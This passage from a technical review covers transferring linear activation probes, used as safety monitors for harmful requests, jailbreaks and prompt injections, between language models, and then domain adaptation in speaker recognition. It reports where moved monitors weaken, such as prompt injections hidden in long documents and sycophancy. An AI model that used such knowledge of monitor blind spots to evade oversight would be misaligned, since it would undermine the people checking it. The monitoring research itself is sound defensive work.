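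The values 8 and 2 in S measure how widely the anchors spread in each direction. The Procrustes map does not use them, which matters a good deal.

Most pairs of models have activations with different numbers of dimensions, so no true rotation between them exists. Alpman and Altun's map preserves lengths and angles within the subspace that the anchors span and drops everything outside it. After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions out of several thousand. Alpman and Altun estimate that this limit alone reduces the directional agreement between a moved mean-difference probe and the target model's own probe by 10–30%, depending on the task.

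### How well the moved probes work

Alpman and Altun tested six models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two sizes of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model can be the source for any of the other five, which makes 30 ordered pairs. The anchors came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia articles. The table gives median AUROCs for the first 12 pairs, which cover the Qwen and Gemma models.

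| What the probe separates | Target's own mean-difference probe | Moved mean-difference probe | Above-chance AUROC kept | Moved logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful and benign requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| unsafe requests and safe ones that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| hard and easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
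| true and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave similar results: mean-difference probes kept 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%. At a false-positive rate of about 5% on XSTest, the moved probe caught 81% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% for the target model's own probe.

The percentages for the last two tasks overstate how good the probes are. The mathematics probe keeps most of its performance but had little to begin with, and its test set has only 108 problems. On TruthfulQA, a developer could fit a better probe on the target than the mean difference. Compared with the target's own logistic probe, the moved one keeps 74%. The layer also matters a lot for this task. The moved probes keep only 59% on the first 12 pairs when the layer is halfway through the models instead of 60% of the way.

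A probe moved to a new model through an intermediate one usually performs almost as well as a probe moved directly. Alpman and Altun moved probes from one model to a second and then to a third, using different anchors for each step. Across five tasks, these two-step moves kept a median of 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUROC of a direct move, but the worst kept only 47%. A company that updates its monitors this way through several generations of models would need to test each monitor.

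These results are for labels that describe the prompt or the truth of a statement. Moved probes did worse on sycophancy, where the label depends on the target model's behaviour. They also did poorly on prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack the model) hidden in documents of about 4,000 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76. Probes fitted on the target model itself, using short prompts, reached only 0.77, so document length probably caused most of that loss.

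A developer could avoid moving a probe by using a classifier that reads only the text, since it doesn't depend on the model. On XSTest, which is built to defeat keyword matching, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.59 and one based on a small language model 0.73, far below the moved probe's 0.97. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found the opposite for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in their dataset share a small vocabulary, and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.98 on the test, above the 0.93 of a probe moved from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B and the 0.67 of one moved to Mistral-7B. For toxicity, the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when the harmful and harmless test texts used similar words, while the moved probe fell from 0.95 to 0.85.

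### Why mean-difference probes move better

The covariance correction, which logistic regression makes implicitly, can help a probe on its own model but hurt it after a move. Alpman and Altun varied the shrinkage γ from nearly 0 up to 1, the mean difference. These are the TruthfulQA results:

| γ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the probe's own model | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
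| AUROC after moving | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.824 |

The probe works best at γ = 0.9 on its original model, but at γ = 1 after the move. Moved probes also worked best at γ = 1 on the other three tasks.

One reason is that low-variance directions, which the correction emphasises, correspond poorly between models. Alpman and Altun took the main directions of within-class variation in the source model, rotated them into the target model and measured how well activations along them agreed. Directions with more variance agreed better in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. Another reason is estimation error. When they split the training texts in half and fitted a probe on each half, the two probes had a cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1.

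More training texts did not close the gap between logistic and mean-difference probes on any of the four tasks. Alpman and Altun had predicted that they would if estimation error were the whole explanation for the gap. On TruthfulQA, with γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 training texts raised AUROC on the source model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the target model from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data helped the probe fit features that only the source model has.

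This makes it harmful to tune a logistic probe the usual way, by cross-validation on the source model, because the penalty that works best there is too weak once the probe moves to the target. A developer who can't check the result on the target is safer using the mean difference, which has nothing to tune.

In one exception to the rule, a probe fitted on one prompt-injection dataset and tested on another with different phrasing had an AUROC after the move of 0.835 with logistic regression and 0.781 with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's moved probes also included a covariance correction and still kept most of their performance. Their maps, layers and prompt formats all differ from Alpman and Altun's, so how much the correction reduces performance probably depends on the set-up.

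### Why a closer fit to the anchors can hurt

A rotation is more restrictive than ridge regression, which can also stretch and shrink directions, or a neural network, which can learn nonlinear maps. Alpman and Altun fitted several such maps and measured the fit on held-out anchors by the cosine between the estimated and actual source activations. The AUROCs are for mean-difference probes, averaged over the four tasks.

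| Map | Cosine on held-out anchors (20,000 anchors) | AUROC with 600 anchors | AUROC with 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Procrustes plus a neural correction | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| neural network | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Every alternative fits the anchors better but moves the probe less well. In the two-dimensional example, a ridge map with λ = 2 multiplies the first source direction by 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and the second by 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The anchors vary less in the second direction, so getting it wrong adds little to the ridge map's error on the anchors, even though a probe may depend on that direction.

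Real anchors are far more uneven. Alpman and Altun ranked directions by how much the 20,000 Wikipedia anchors vary along them. The top quarter contained 97% of the variance, but the other three quarters still accounted for 20% of the squared length of the target's own TruthfulQA probe and 40% of that of its mathematics probe. Ridge regression multiplied components in the top quarter by 0.88 on average and those in the bottom quarter by 0.12. At these averages, a probe that relied equally on one direction from the top quarter and one from the bottom would turn by 37°.

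The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, about 0.02 in AUROC with 20,000 anchors. Probes from the ridge map had an average cosine of only 0.09 with the target's own mean difference, compared with 0.43 for Procrustes, but the ridge probes still reached an AUROC of 0.87.

Ridge regression loses its disadvantage when the anchors come from the task's own domain. Alpman and Altun tested a one-step version that predicts the old probe's scores directly from target activations. It trailed Procrustes by 0.034 with Wikipedia anchors, but the two tied at about 0.90 when the anchors were unlabelled texts like those the probe would have to judge. This supports the explanation, because such texts vary along the directions the probe uses, so the regression should not suppress them.

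### More anchors, mixed anchors and several sources

The choice of texts matters more than the number of texts. The last column of the table shows results on the prompt-injection test with changed phrasing. All results are for mean-difference probes moved with Procrustes.

| Anchors | Average AUROC on the four tasks | AUROC on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 600 Wikipedia sentences | 0.878 | 0.781 |
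| 5,000 Wikipedia sentences | 0.888 | 0.849 |
| 600 mixed texts | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| 5,000 mixed texts | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| up to 600 texts from the task's own domain | 0.902 | 0.914 |

The mixed set had equal parts of Wikipedia prose, code, dialogue and text in ten non-English languages. On prompt injection, 600 mixed texts did better than 5,000 Wikipedia sentences. The gain came from the dialogue and the non-English text, while code alone added almost nothing. Dialogue alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.028, so a mixture is safer than using only one kind of text.

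Texts from the task's own domain gave the best results. Most of the improvement on the four tasks came from TruthfulQA, where AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.857. The TruthfulQA anchors used the same question-and-answer template as the test, which explains part of the gain. Production traffic would offer a similar advantage because it has the same format as the texts the probe will classify.

A company that has monitored several earlier models can also move a probe from each and average them. Alpman and Altun scaled each moved mean-difference probe to length 1 before averaging, and used only sources from families other than the target's. Compared with a typical single source, this raised AUROC by 0.006 on XSTest, 0.012 on mathematics and 0.018 on TruthfulQA, closing 38–46% of the gap to the target's own probe. Averaging partly cancels errors peculiar to one source. The second source family helped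 more than the third, which added at most 0.004. Averaging combined with 20,000 anchors brought the TruthfulQA probe's AUROC to 0.838.

Even without these additions, a moved probe does as well as one fitted on a few to several dozen labelled target examples, depending on the task.

### Relative representations

The angle-based probes of Bakker and Louizos need no fitted map. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v from the same model, the angle is

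arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, so the probe has 300 weights. Bakker and Louizos credit the idea to Moschella and colleagues (2023), who used it for other kinds of neural networks. The method relies on much the same assumption as Procrustes, since rotating or uniformly scaling all activations leaves the angles unchanged.

Their main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so the developer doesn't have to choose matching layers. They also use labels on the available source models to test each source's probe on the other sources, then move the best one to the target. The moved probes reached an AUROC of 0.864 and 0.836 on two tests for unsafe replies, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes of the same kind fitted on the target. On predicting from the first 128 tokens whether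 a mathematics solution would be correct, the moved probe reached 0.780, compared with 0.818 for the fitted one. A probe for the correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one with almost no loss, 0.948 against 0.960.

Some moves failed completely. The mathematics probe scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe fitted on that model reached 0.79. TruthfulQA probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B were near chance, although a probe fitted on that model worked well. In both cases the target model contained the information, but the moved probe failed to extract it. Nothing in the unlabelled anchors indicated these failures.

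Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on all 30 pairs. With logistic probes, the all-layer angles averaged 0.712 on the four tasks and Procrustes averaged 0.820. With mean-difference probes, the figures were 0.706 and 0.878. The angles also take more resources, because the monitor has to read every layer and store 148 megabytes of anchor activations.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Bakker and Louizos's method, because Alpman and Altun used the Wikipedia anchors for both methods, whereas Bakker and Louizos take anchors from the probe's own training texts. Angles to unrelated text may carry little information about the concept, or may relate to it differently in each model. Bakker and Louizos found weaker results when the test texts lay far from the anchors. The angles also change when all activations shift by a constant, as they can between models. On the prompt-injection test,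 angles from a single layer gave an AUROC of 0.43 without centring and 0.61 with it.

But taking the anchors from the training texts limits where the method is useful, since a developer who has those texts and labels that are valid for the new model can simply refit the probe. The method is more clearly useful when the labels would have to be collected again for each model, as with "this solution will be correct", or when the owner of the data can share the texts but not the labels.

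### Stitching

Model stitching is an older way to compare two networks. A researcher connects the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another through a small trained adapter, then checks whether the combined model still works. Bakker and Louizos cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) for this approach. Moving a probe is a simpler version in which only the probe receives the mapped activations. Mapping errors in directions the probe doesn't use do no harm, whereas in a stitched model all the later layers process them.

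Evidence is mixed on whether a rotation is good enough for this harder task. Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated activations back into a running model, but the results did not meet the criteria the two had set beforehand. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) had more success with models trained separately on different languages. A single Procrustes map, fitted on translated sentences, transferred facts such as a country's capital from an English model into others. It recovered most of the effect of inserting the receiving model's own activations.

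Stitching usually also requires a task to train the adapter on. The adapter can then learn to solve the task without matching the two models' activations, and Lee and Kondor cite researchers who prefer direct matching for this reason. Direct matching is also the only option for a safety probe with no target labels.

### Whether the anchors have to cover the concept

Lee and Kondor found that probes can transfer badly when the anchors are neutral text. They moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B using 5,000 movie reviews as anchors. The sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.97, but the toxicity probe scored only 0.60 and the jailbreak probe 0.52. With user messages from ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations labelled for toxicity, the toxicity and jailbreak probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. Lee and Kondor concluded that anchors must come from the domain of the concept. However, Alpman and Altun's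 harmful-request probes scored at least 0.97 with 600 sentences from Wikipedia.

| | Lee and Kondor | Alpman and Altun |
|---|---|---|
| Models | one pair from the same family | 30 pairs, four families |
| Neutral anchors | 5,000 movie reviews | 600 Wikipedia sentences |
| Map | ridge regression, penalty of 0.0001 | Procrustes |
| Probe | logistic regression | mean difference |
| Layer | 75% of the way through | 60% of the way through |

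Several of these differences can't explain the conflict. Lee and Kondor had more anchors and more closely related models, which should have helped. Ridge regression isn't enough to cause the failure either. When Alpman and Altun used it with their 600 Wikipedia sentences, the mean-difference probe scored 0.93 on XSTest, and a logistic probe scored 0.92 on another set of harmful requests. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps also worked on neutral text, though they didn't test safety concepts.

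The size of the ridge penalty may be the important difference. Alpman and Altun chose theirs by cross-validation, so the map shrank directions that the anchors barely covered. A penalty of 0.0001 hardly shrinks them, so the map can give them large and mostly arbitrary weights, and a toxic message that varies along them gets a meaningless score. Lee and Kondor's results with other numbers of anchors fit this account. With anchors drawn from a mixture of their concept datasets, average AUROC over five concepts was 0.73 with 100 anchors, only 0.76 with 5,000, and 0.84 with 20,000.

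The text itself probably matters too. Movie reviews are all opinions about films, while Wikipedia covers wars, crimes, drugs and diseases. Fitting a map on Wikipedia therefore exposes it to at least some of the variation that a harmfulness probe uses. Separating the two explanations would require fitting a Procrustes map or a properly penalised ridge map on the movie reviews, and neither paper reports doing so.

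The papers also differ on which map is better. In Lee and Kondor's experiment with mixed anchors, ridge regression reached 0.86 with all 76,000 rows (about 21,000 different texts), while Procrustes levelled off at about 0.75. Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason to prefer a more flexible map. If two models produce identical outputs through a linear final layer, under mild conditions an invertible linear map, possibly with a constant shift, connects their last activations. Such a map can stretch directions as well as rotate them. Lee and Kondor's anchors came from the training sets of the concepts they tested. With anchors like these, Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression caught up with Procrustes, but their Procrustes map also did well, so the poor result for Procrustes in Lee and Kondor's experiment remains unexplained.

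Both papers found that anchor text from the probe's own domain works best, and this text needs no labels, so their disagreement matters less to a developer choosing anchors. If only neutral text is available, the safer combination is a varied set of texts, a Procrustes map and a mean-difference probe. As in realignment, the anchors should include some texts that the old probe scores highly.

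## Speaker recognition: how many target speakers are needed

Realignment and anchor maps rely on running the same text through two models, so they don't apply when only the inputs change. Speaker recognition researchers have measured this case closely because their systems make more errors when the kind of recording changes.

The task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, who need not appear in the training data. Each label identifies the speaker, so the amount of target data depends on both the number of speakers and the number of recordings per speaker.

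### From a recording to a score

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for I-Vector Speaker Recognition* (Garcia-Romero, McCree and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard system of the time. An extractor turns each recording, whatever its length, into an i-vector, a list of 600 numbers. The system subtracts the average i-vector, rescales the result so that recordings vary equally in every direction (whitening), and scales each vector to length 1 (length normalisation). The back end then compares two vectors and returns a score.

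The extractor and the normalisation can be trained on unlabelled recordings, but the back end needs labels that show which recordings share a speaker. Researchers typically fitted it on tens of thousands of recordings from thousands of people. Neural networks have since replaced the i-vector extractor, but *Generalized domain adaptation framework for parametric back-end in speaker recognition* (2023) still adapts the same kind of back end.

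This back end is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a relative of Fisher's formula for probes. It treats each vector as a sum of two parts:

x = y + e

Here y is the speaker's own average and e is whatever differs in this recording, such as the telephone, background noise or echo. The between-speaker covariance B describes how y varies from person to person. The within-speaker covariance W describes how e varies, and corresponds to the within-class covariance Σ of a probe. The score compares two explanations of a pair of vectors:

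score = log [p(x₁, x₂ | same speaker) / p(x₁, x₂ | different speakers)]

A score above 0 favours the same speaker. With one-dimensional vectors measured from the overall average, T = B + W and ρ = B/T, the score is

−½ log(1 − ρ²) + [2ρx₁x₂ − ρ²(x₁² + x₂²)] / [2T(1 − ρ²)]

Suppose the back end learned B = 4 and W = 1 on the source, and two target recordings lie at 4 and 1. The score is −0.73, which indicates different speakers. If the target contains more kinds of telephone, so that the true variation within a speaker is W = 4, the correct score for the same recordings is +0.12, which slightly favours the same speaker.

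### The 2013 Domain Adaptation Challenge

MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed a test of this problem for a 2013 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. *Unsupervised Clustering Approaches for Domain Adaptation in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Shum, Reynolds and colleagues, 2014) describes the data. The source is Switchboard, a set of English telephone conversations, and the target is calls from the speaker recognition evaluations that the US standards institute NIST ran between 2004 and 2008.

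| | Switchboard (source) | Earlier NIST calls (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 3,114 | 3,790 |
| Recordings | 33,039 | 36,470 |
| Recordings per speaker | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Telephones per speaker | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The test uses telephone calls from NIST's 2010 evaluation, with 7,169 pairs from the same speaker and 408,950 from different speakers. The results give the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Shum and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time:

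| Extractor fitted on | Whitening fitted on | Back end fitted on | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| source | source | source | 6.92% |
| source | target | source | 5.54% |
| source | target | target | 2.30% |
| target | target | target | 2.43% |

The unadapted system makes three times as many errors as one with a target back end. Whitening on unlabelled target recordings removes 30% of the difference, and the labelled back end removes the other 70%. Refitting the extractor doesn't help. The 5.54% system also requires the labelled source vectors, because the researchers whitened those with the target statistics too and then refitted the back end on them.

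The equal error rate doesn't measure how well a system performs at a threshold the developer set in advance. When Alan McCree, one of the researchers, presented the work in a 2014 talk recorded by SuperLectures, an audience member objected that a threefold loss might be a hundredfold loss at a fixed threshold. McCree agreed that the team had neglected this.

The loss was surprisingly large, given how similar the two collections look. Shum and colleagues checked the speakers' ages and languages, but neither explained it, even though the NIST calls include more than 20 languages. The age of the recordings was more informative. A back end fitted only on the newest parts of Switchboard, which contain mobile calls from around 1999 and 2000, had an error rate of 4.67%. Adding one part from 1997 lowered it to 3.51%, but adding the remaining, mostly older parts raised it to 5.54%. The shift from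 landlines to mobile phones is therefore a likely cause, though Shum and colleagues only conjecture this.

Dropping old source data thus closed 63% of the gap between 5.54% and 2.30% without any target labels. But the researchers could identify the best subset only by looking at the test results. Two automatic rules for choosing the source recordings most like the target improved on 5.54% but didn't match the best subset's 3.51%. Once the researchers adapted the back end to the target, using all of Switchboard worked best.

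### Mixing old and new covariances

The simplest way to use labelled target recordings is to estimate B and W from them and discard the old matrices. This works badly with few speakers because, for example, 100 speakers can show how people differ along at most 99 of the 600 dimensions. A probe's covariance is similarly hard to estimate from few texts.

Interpolation keeps part of the old back end:

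W_new = αW_target + (1 − α)W_source

B_new = αB_target + (1 − α)B_source

The weight α ranges from 0, which leaves the old back end unchanged, to 1, which uses only the target data. The calculation needs the old covariance matrices but not the source recordings.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the labelled target recordings give the correct values B = 4 and W = 4. With α = 0.7, the new W is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, while B stays at 4. The score for the two recordings becomes +0.10, close to the correct +0.12. With only a few target speakers, the target estimates would be noisy, and mixing in the old values would limit how much that noise could change the score.

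Garcia-Romero and McCree (2014), in *Supervised domain adaptation for I-vector based speaker recognition*, compared four ways to adapt the back end with labels and found that they performed similarly. Describing their data-size curve in the talk, McCree said that adaptation with 100 labelled target speakers closed about 70% of the gap. That would put the equal error rate near 3.3%. At roughly ten recordings per speaker, 100 speakers would provide about 1,000 labelled recordings.

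Shum and colleagues also tested larger target sets. With 1,000 labelled speakers, interpolation had an error rate of 2.37%, closing 98% of the gap, while a back end fitted on the target data alone had 2.77%. With all 3,790 speakers, the error rates were 2.23% for interpolation and 2.30% for the target-only back end. The first 100 speakers therefore reduce the error more than all the others combined. The source data still help slightly when the target set is larger than the source set.

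These results use the α that worked best on the test, which a developer without labelled test data can't find. Fortunately, α doesn't need to be exact. Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 0.7 without tuning and still did well (*Improving Speaker Recognition Performance in the Domain Adaptation Challenge*). McCree also mentioned a Bayesian version, in which α grows with the number of target recordings.

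The two covariances can have separate weights. Shum and colleagues found the lowest error with a weight of 0.8 for W and 0.4 for B, using the full target set and labels from clustering. One likely reason is that the target data contain more information about W. The 3,790 speakers provide 3,790 examples of how people differ, while their 36,470 recordings provide almost 33,000 independent examples of how recordings of one person differ. The change in telephones should also affect W more than B. *Domain adaptation via within-class covariance correction in I-vector based speaker recognition systems* (Glembek, Ma and colleagues, 2014) corrects only the within-speaker covariance and reports up to 70% fewer errors on the same challenge.

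### Getting speaker labels by clustering

The challenge rules allowed systems to use the target recordings but not their labels. Garcia-Romero and colleagues used the old back end to guess which recordings shared a speaker, then treated the guesses as labels. McCree said in the talk that Garcia-Romero had expected this to fail, because the old back end has the wrong covariances for the target, yet the method relies on it to find the right ones.

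The procedure has five steps:

1. Score every pair of target recordings with the old back end. With 36,470 recordings, there are 665 million pairs.
2. Start with each recording in its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two clusters whose recordings have the highest average pair score.
3. Stop when the average score for the next merge favours different speakers.
4. Treat each cluster as one speaker and estimate B and W.
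5. Interpolate these estimates with the old matrices.

Suppose four recordings have these pair scores: AB 6, CD 4, AD 1, BD −1, AC −3 and BC −5. The procedure first merges A with B, then C with D. The four scores between these two clusters average −2, so with a threshold of 0 the procedure stops at two speakers. Judged on its own score, the pair AD would have counted as the same speaker. Averaging over several pairs corrects some of the old back end's mistakes, which is probably much of why the method works.

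Zero is the right stopping point only if the scores are correct log ratios, and on the target they aren't. Garcia-Romero and colleagues therefore recalibrated them without labels. They fitted two Gaussian distributions with a shared variance v to all the target scores, one centred on μ_same and the other on μ_diff. Under this model, a raw score s corresponds to a log ratio of

(μ_same − μ_diff)(s − (μ_same + μ_diff)/2) / v

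This is zero at the midpoint between the two centres, so merging stops when the average score falls below the midpoint. If the centres were −20 and 10, merging would stop below −5.

Two choices with more theory behind them did worse. PLDA's own formula for comparing whole clusters assumes that recordings of one speaker vary independently, but real recordings often share a telephone or a room. McCree said the formula didn't work well at all. Garcia-Romero and colleagues also tried choosing the number of clusters by the likelihood of the data under the PLDA model, which gave 9,300 speakers instead of 3,790. Unsupervised calibration gave 2,911.

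The whole procedure recovered 85% of the gap, lowering the equal error rate from 5.55% to about 2.8%. By that measure, using the unlabelled target set was better than using 100 labelled speakers but worse than using 1,000.

### Why more unlabelled speakers stop helping

Garcia-Romero and colleagues repeated the experiment on random subsets of the target speakers. With true labels, every increase in the number of speakers lowered the error, though by less each time. With clustered labels, the error stopped improving beyond about 1,000 speakers. The equal error rates of Shum and colleagues, who gave their clustering algorithm the true number of speakers, show much the same pattern:

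| Target speakers | Labels | Target covariances only | Interpolated with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | true | 2.77% | 2.37% |
| 1,000 | clustered | 3.16% | 2.55% |
| 3,790 | true | 2.30% | 2.23% |
| 3,790 | clustered | not given | 2.58% |

Garcia-Romero and colleagues tested two explanations for the plateau. It remained when they stopped the merging at the true number of speakers, but disappeared when they also computed the pair scores with a back end fitted on the true target labels. The old back end's scores therefore caused the plateau.

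More data reduces random errors in the covariance estimates but not the old back end's systematic errors. If the back end underestimates how much a voice changes between telephones, it will tend to put a person's landline and mobile calls in separate clusters. The estimate of W then lacks the variation between telephones that the target data should have added, however many speakers the set contains.

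Clustering also gets harder as the number of speakers grows. With ten recordings per speaker, 100 speakers give 4,500 pairs from the same speaker and 495,000 from different speakers, a ratio of 1 to 110. With 1,000 speakers the ratio is 1 to 1,110, so each recording has many more chances to resemble one from a different speaker. Shum and colleagues found that clustering errors increased with the number of speakers.

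Repeating the procedure, using the adapted back end to cluster again, gave Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues no better results on the full target set after several rounds than after one. Shum and colleagues did see improvements in pilot experiments, which settled within five rounds, and Garcia-Romero and colleagues expected repetition to help close the remaining 15% of the gap.

They had more success with a better extractor, which used a neural network trained on 300 hours of Switchboard to recognise speech sounds, so it needed no target data. The table gives the equal error rate and a detection cost, which weights the false-acceptance rate 999 times as heavily as the false-rejection rate. The detection cost is therefore more relevant to an alarm that must rarely go off by mistake.

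| System | Equal error rate, old extractor | Equal error rate, neural extractor | Detection cost, old extractor | Detection cost, neural extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unadapted | 6.92% | 4.20% | 0.682 | 0.504 |
| target whitening | 5.55% | 3.31% | 0.627 | 0.431 |
| whitening, clustering and interpolation | 2.72% | 2.09% | 0.445 | 0.271 |
| back end from target labels | 2.32% | 1.82% | 0.399 | 0.260 |

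With the neural extractor, the system adapted without labels beats the old system with all the target labels, 2.09% against 2.32%. Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a better starting system recovers more of the gap because it clusters the target data more accurately. Measured from the unadapted system, the share recovered does rise by detection cost, from 84% with the old extractor to 95% with the new one, but by equal error rate it falls from 91% to 89%. Better clustering may therefore matter mainly where false acceptances have to be very rare.

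### Why a wrong speaker count does little damage

The estimate of 2,911 speakers is 23% too low, but Garcia-Romero and colleagues found that knowing the true number would hardly have improved recognition. The back end uses the clusters only to estimate two covariance matrices, which does not require the speakers' identities. When clustering mistakenly merges two speakers, their voices are usually similar, so the matrices change only a little.

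The one-dimensional example shows roughly how much these merges change the score. Suppose the true target values are B = 4 and W = 4, and each of the 879 missing speakers has been merged with one other speaker whose average is 2 away. The variance within each merged cluster is then 4 + (2/2)² = 5. These clusters contain 46% of the speakers, so the estimate of W rises to 4.46. The total variance stays at 8, so the estimate of B falls to 3.54. After interpolation with α = 0.7, the score for the pair of recordings is +0.12, compared with +0.10 when every label is correct.

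Interpolation further reduces the effect of clustering errors. Shum and colleagues compared hierarchical clustering, the merging procedure described above, with two algorithms that follow random walks between similar recordings. On sets of 1,000 speakers, the algorithms wrongly assigned 7.4% to 18.2% of recordings. Equal error rates were 3.16% to 3.45% when the back end used only the clustered target data, and 2.55% to 2.71% after interpolation.

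Too few clusters did less harm than too many. On the full target set, an estimate of 3,196 speakers led to an equal error rate of 2.53%, slightly lower than the 2.58% with the true number. Shum and colleagues suggest that merging different people makes W larger and that this extra uncertainty somehow helps, but they leave the question open. The harm from too many clusters is easier to explain, because splitting a person's recordings between clusters removes the large differences between recordings that W is supposed to describe.

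### More speakers or more recordings of each

The challenge was a favourable test for clustering because its unlabelled set was a labelled research collection with the labels hidden, and the speakers averaged almost ten calls each. McCree pointed out in the talk that W can't be learned if every speaker appears only once. A company that records thousands of customers who each call once could still whiten its vectors, but clustering would find almost no pairs of calls from the same speaker.

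Bousquet and Rouvier (2020), in *Adaptation strategy and clustering from scratch for new domains in speaker recognition*, studied smaller target sets with vectors from a neural network. They adapted from mostly English telephone speech to Arabic, varying the number of speakers, up to 310, and the number of recordings per speaker. In their talk on SuperLectures, they reported a clear gain over the unadapted system with as few as 50 speakers.

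For the same total number of recordings, using more speakers gave better results than using more recordings of each speaker. For example, 100 speakers with 25 recordings each are more useful than 50 speakers with 50 each. A person's fiftieth recording adds little information about how that person's voice varies and none about how people differ.

Speaker labels also helped less in this experiment than in the 2013 challenge. On a set of about 250 speakers, adaptation without speaker labels had an equal error rate of around 7%, and true labels lowered it to around 6%. Clustering came close to the result with true labels, although it estimated about 300 speakers. To choose that number, Bousquet and Rouvier tried many values. For each, they treated the clusters as real speakers, built artificial test pairs from them and measured the error rate. The error fell quickly as the number of clusters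 increased, then levelled off somewhat above the true number of speakers. The method needed no labelled target recordings, even to choose the number of clusters.

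## Speaker recognition: what to do when the target data are poor

The 2013 challenge supplied almost ten recordings of each target speaker, usually made on several telephones. A company's recordings may be much poorer, with only one or two calls per customer, many calls from a single phone, or no record of who called. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Speaker Verification Domain Adaptation With Inadequate In-Domain Data*, Borgström, Singer and colleagues reproduced these faults by removing recordings or labels from the challenge data. They found that using correct speaker labels can make adaptation much worse.

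### Four ways to adapt the back end

Borgström and colleagues started from a back end fitted on the source and compared four methods:

- **Whitening** uses the target recordings only to re-centre and rescale the voice vectors.
- **Point-estimate adaptation** is the interpolation of old and new covariances described earlier. It treats the average of a speaker's recordings as that speaker's true voice.
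- **Supervised Bayesian adaptation** also uses speaker labels, but allows for error in each speaker's average.
- **Unsupervised Bayesian adaptation**, their own proposal, ignores the labels and treats every recording as if it came from a different person.

The last three methods give the target data and the old back end equal weight (α = 0.5). The table shows equal error rates.

| Method | Two recordings per speaker (about 7,600) | One phone number per speaker (about 24,000) | Full set (about 36,000) |
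|---|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 6.41% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| whitening | 5.25% | 5.17% | 5.20% |
| point estimates | 3.18% | 5.51% | 2.54% |
| supervised Bayesian | 2.74% | 5.47% | 2.40% |
| unsupervised Bayesian | 2.92% | 3.07% | 2.96% |

Labels still help a little with two random recordings per speaker. When all of a speaker's recordings come from one phone number, both methods that use labels do worse than whitening alone, even though they have three times as many recordings as in the two-recording set. The unsupervised method performs about equally well on all three sets. On the full set, ignoring the labels makes its results about half a percentage point worse.

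### Why correct labels can mislead

As before, a voice vector is x = y + e, where the speaker's part y has variance B and the recording's part e has variance W. With N recordings of a speaker, the average is

y + (e₁ + … + e_N)/N

If the e terms are independent, these averages vary between speakers by B + W/N instead of B, and the recordings vary around them by W(1 − 1/N) instead of W. In the one-dimensional example, where the true target values of B and W are both 4, two recordings per speaker give estimates of 6 for B and 2 for W, and ten give 4.4 and 3.6.

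Supervised Bayesian adaptation corrects this by multiplying each speaker's average, measured from the overall mean, by B/(B + W/N) and then adding the remaining uncertainty, BW/(NB + W), to the variance estimate. For N = 2, the multiplier is 2/3 and the uncertainty is 1.33. The averages had a variance of 6, so the new estimate of B is 6 × (2/3)² + 1.33 = 4, the correct value. In practice B and W are unknown, so the algorithm starts from the source values and repeats the calculation. This correction is why the Bayesian method does better with two recordings per speaker.

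The correction fails when all of a speaker's recordings come from the same telephone. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of W come from differences between telephones and 1 from everything else. Averaging can't remove the telephone's contribution, because it is the same in every recording of a speaker. With many recordings, the estimates approach B = 7 and W = 1. The Bayesian formula doesn't prevent this, because its uncertainty term shrinks as N grows, however similar the recordings are.

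A back end with these values treats a change of telephone as a change of speaker. For the two recordings at 4 and 1, the correct score is +0.12 and the unadapted back end gives −0.73. The new estimates give −0.88. Averaging them equally with the source values gives −0.83, which is still worse than no adaptation.

Treating each recording as a different person avoids the error because N is then always 1, and the uncertainty term never shrinks. The method relies on the total variance of the target recordings, S, which is still correct in this example. Different speakers use different telephones, so S includes the variation between telephones and equals 8. To divide S between B and W, the method repeats the update

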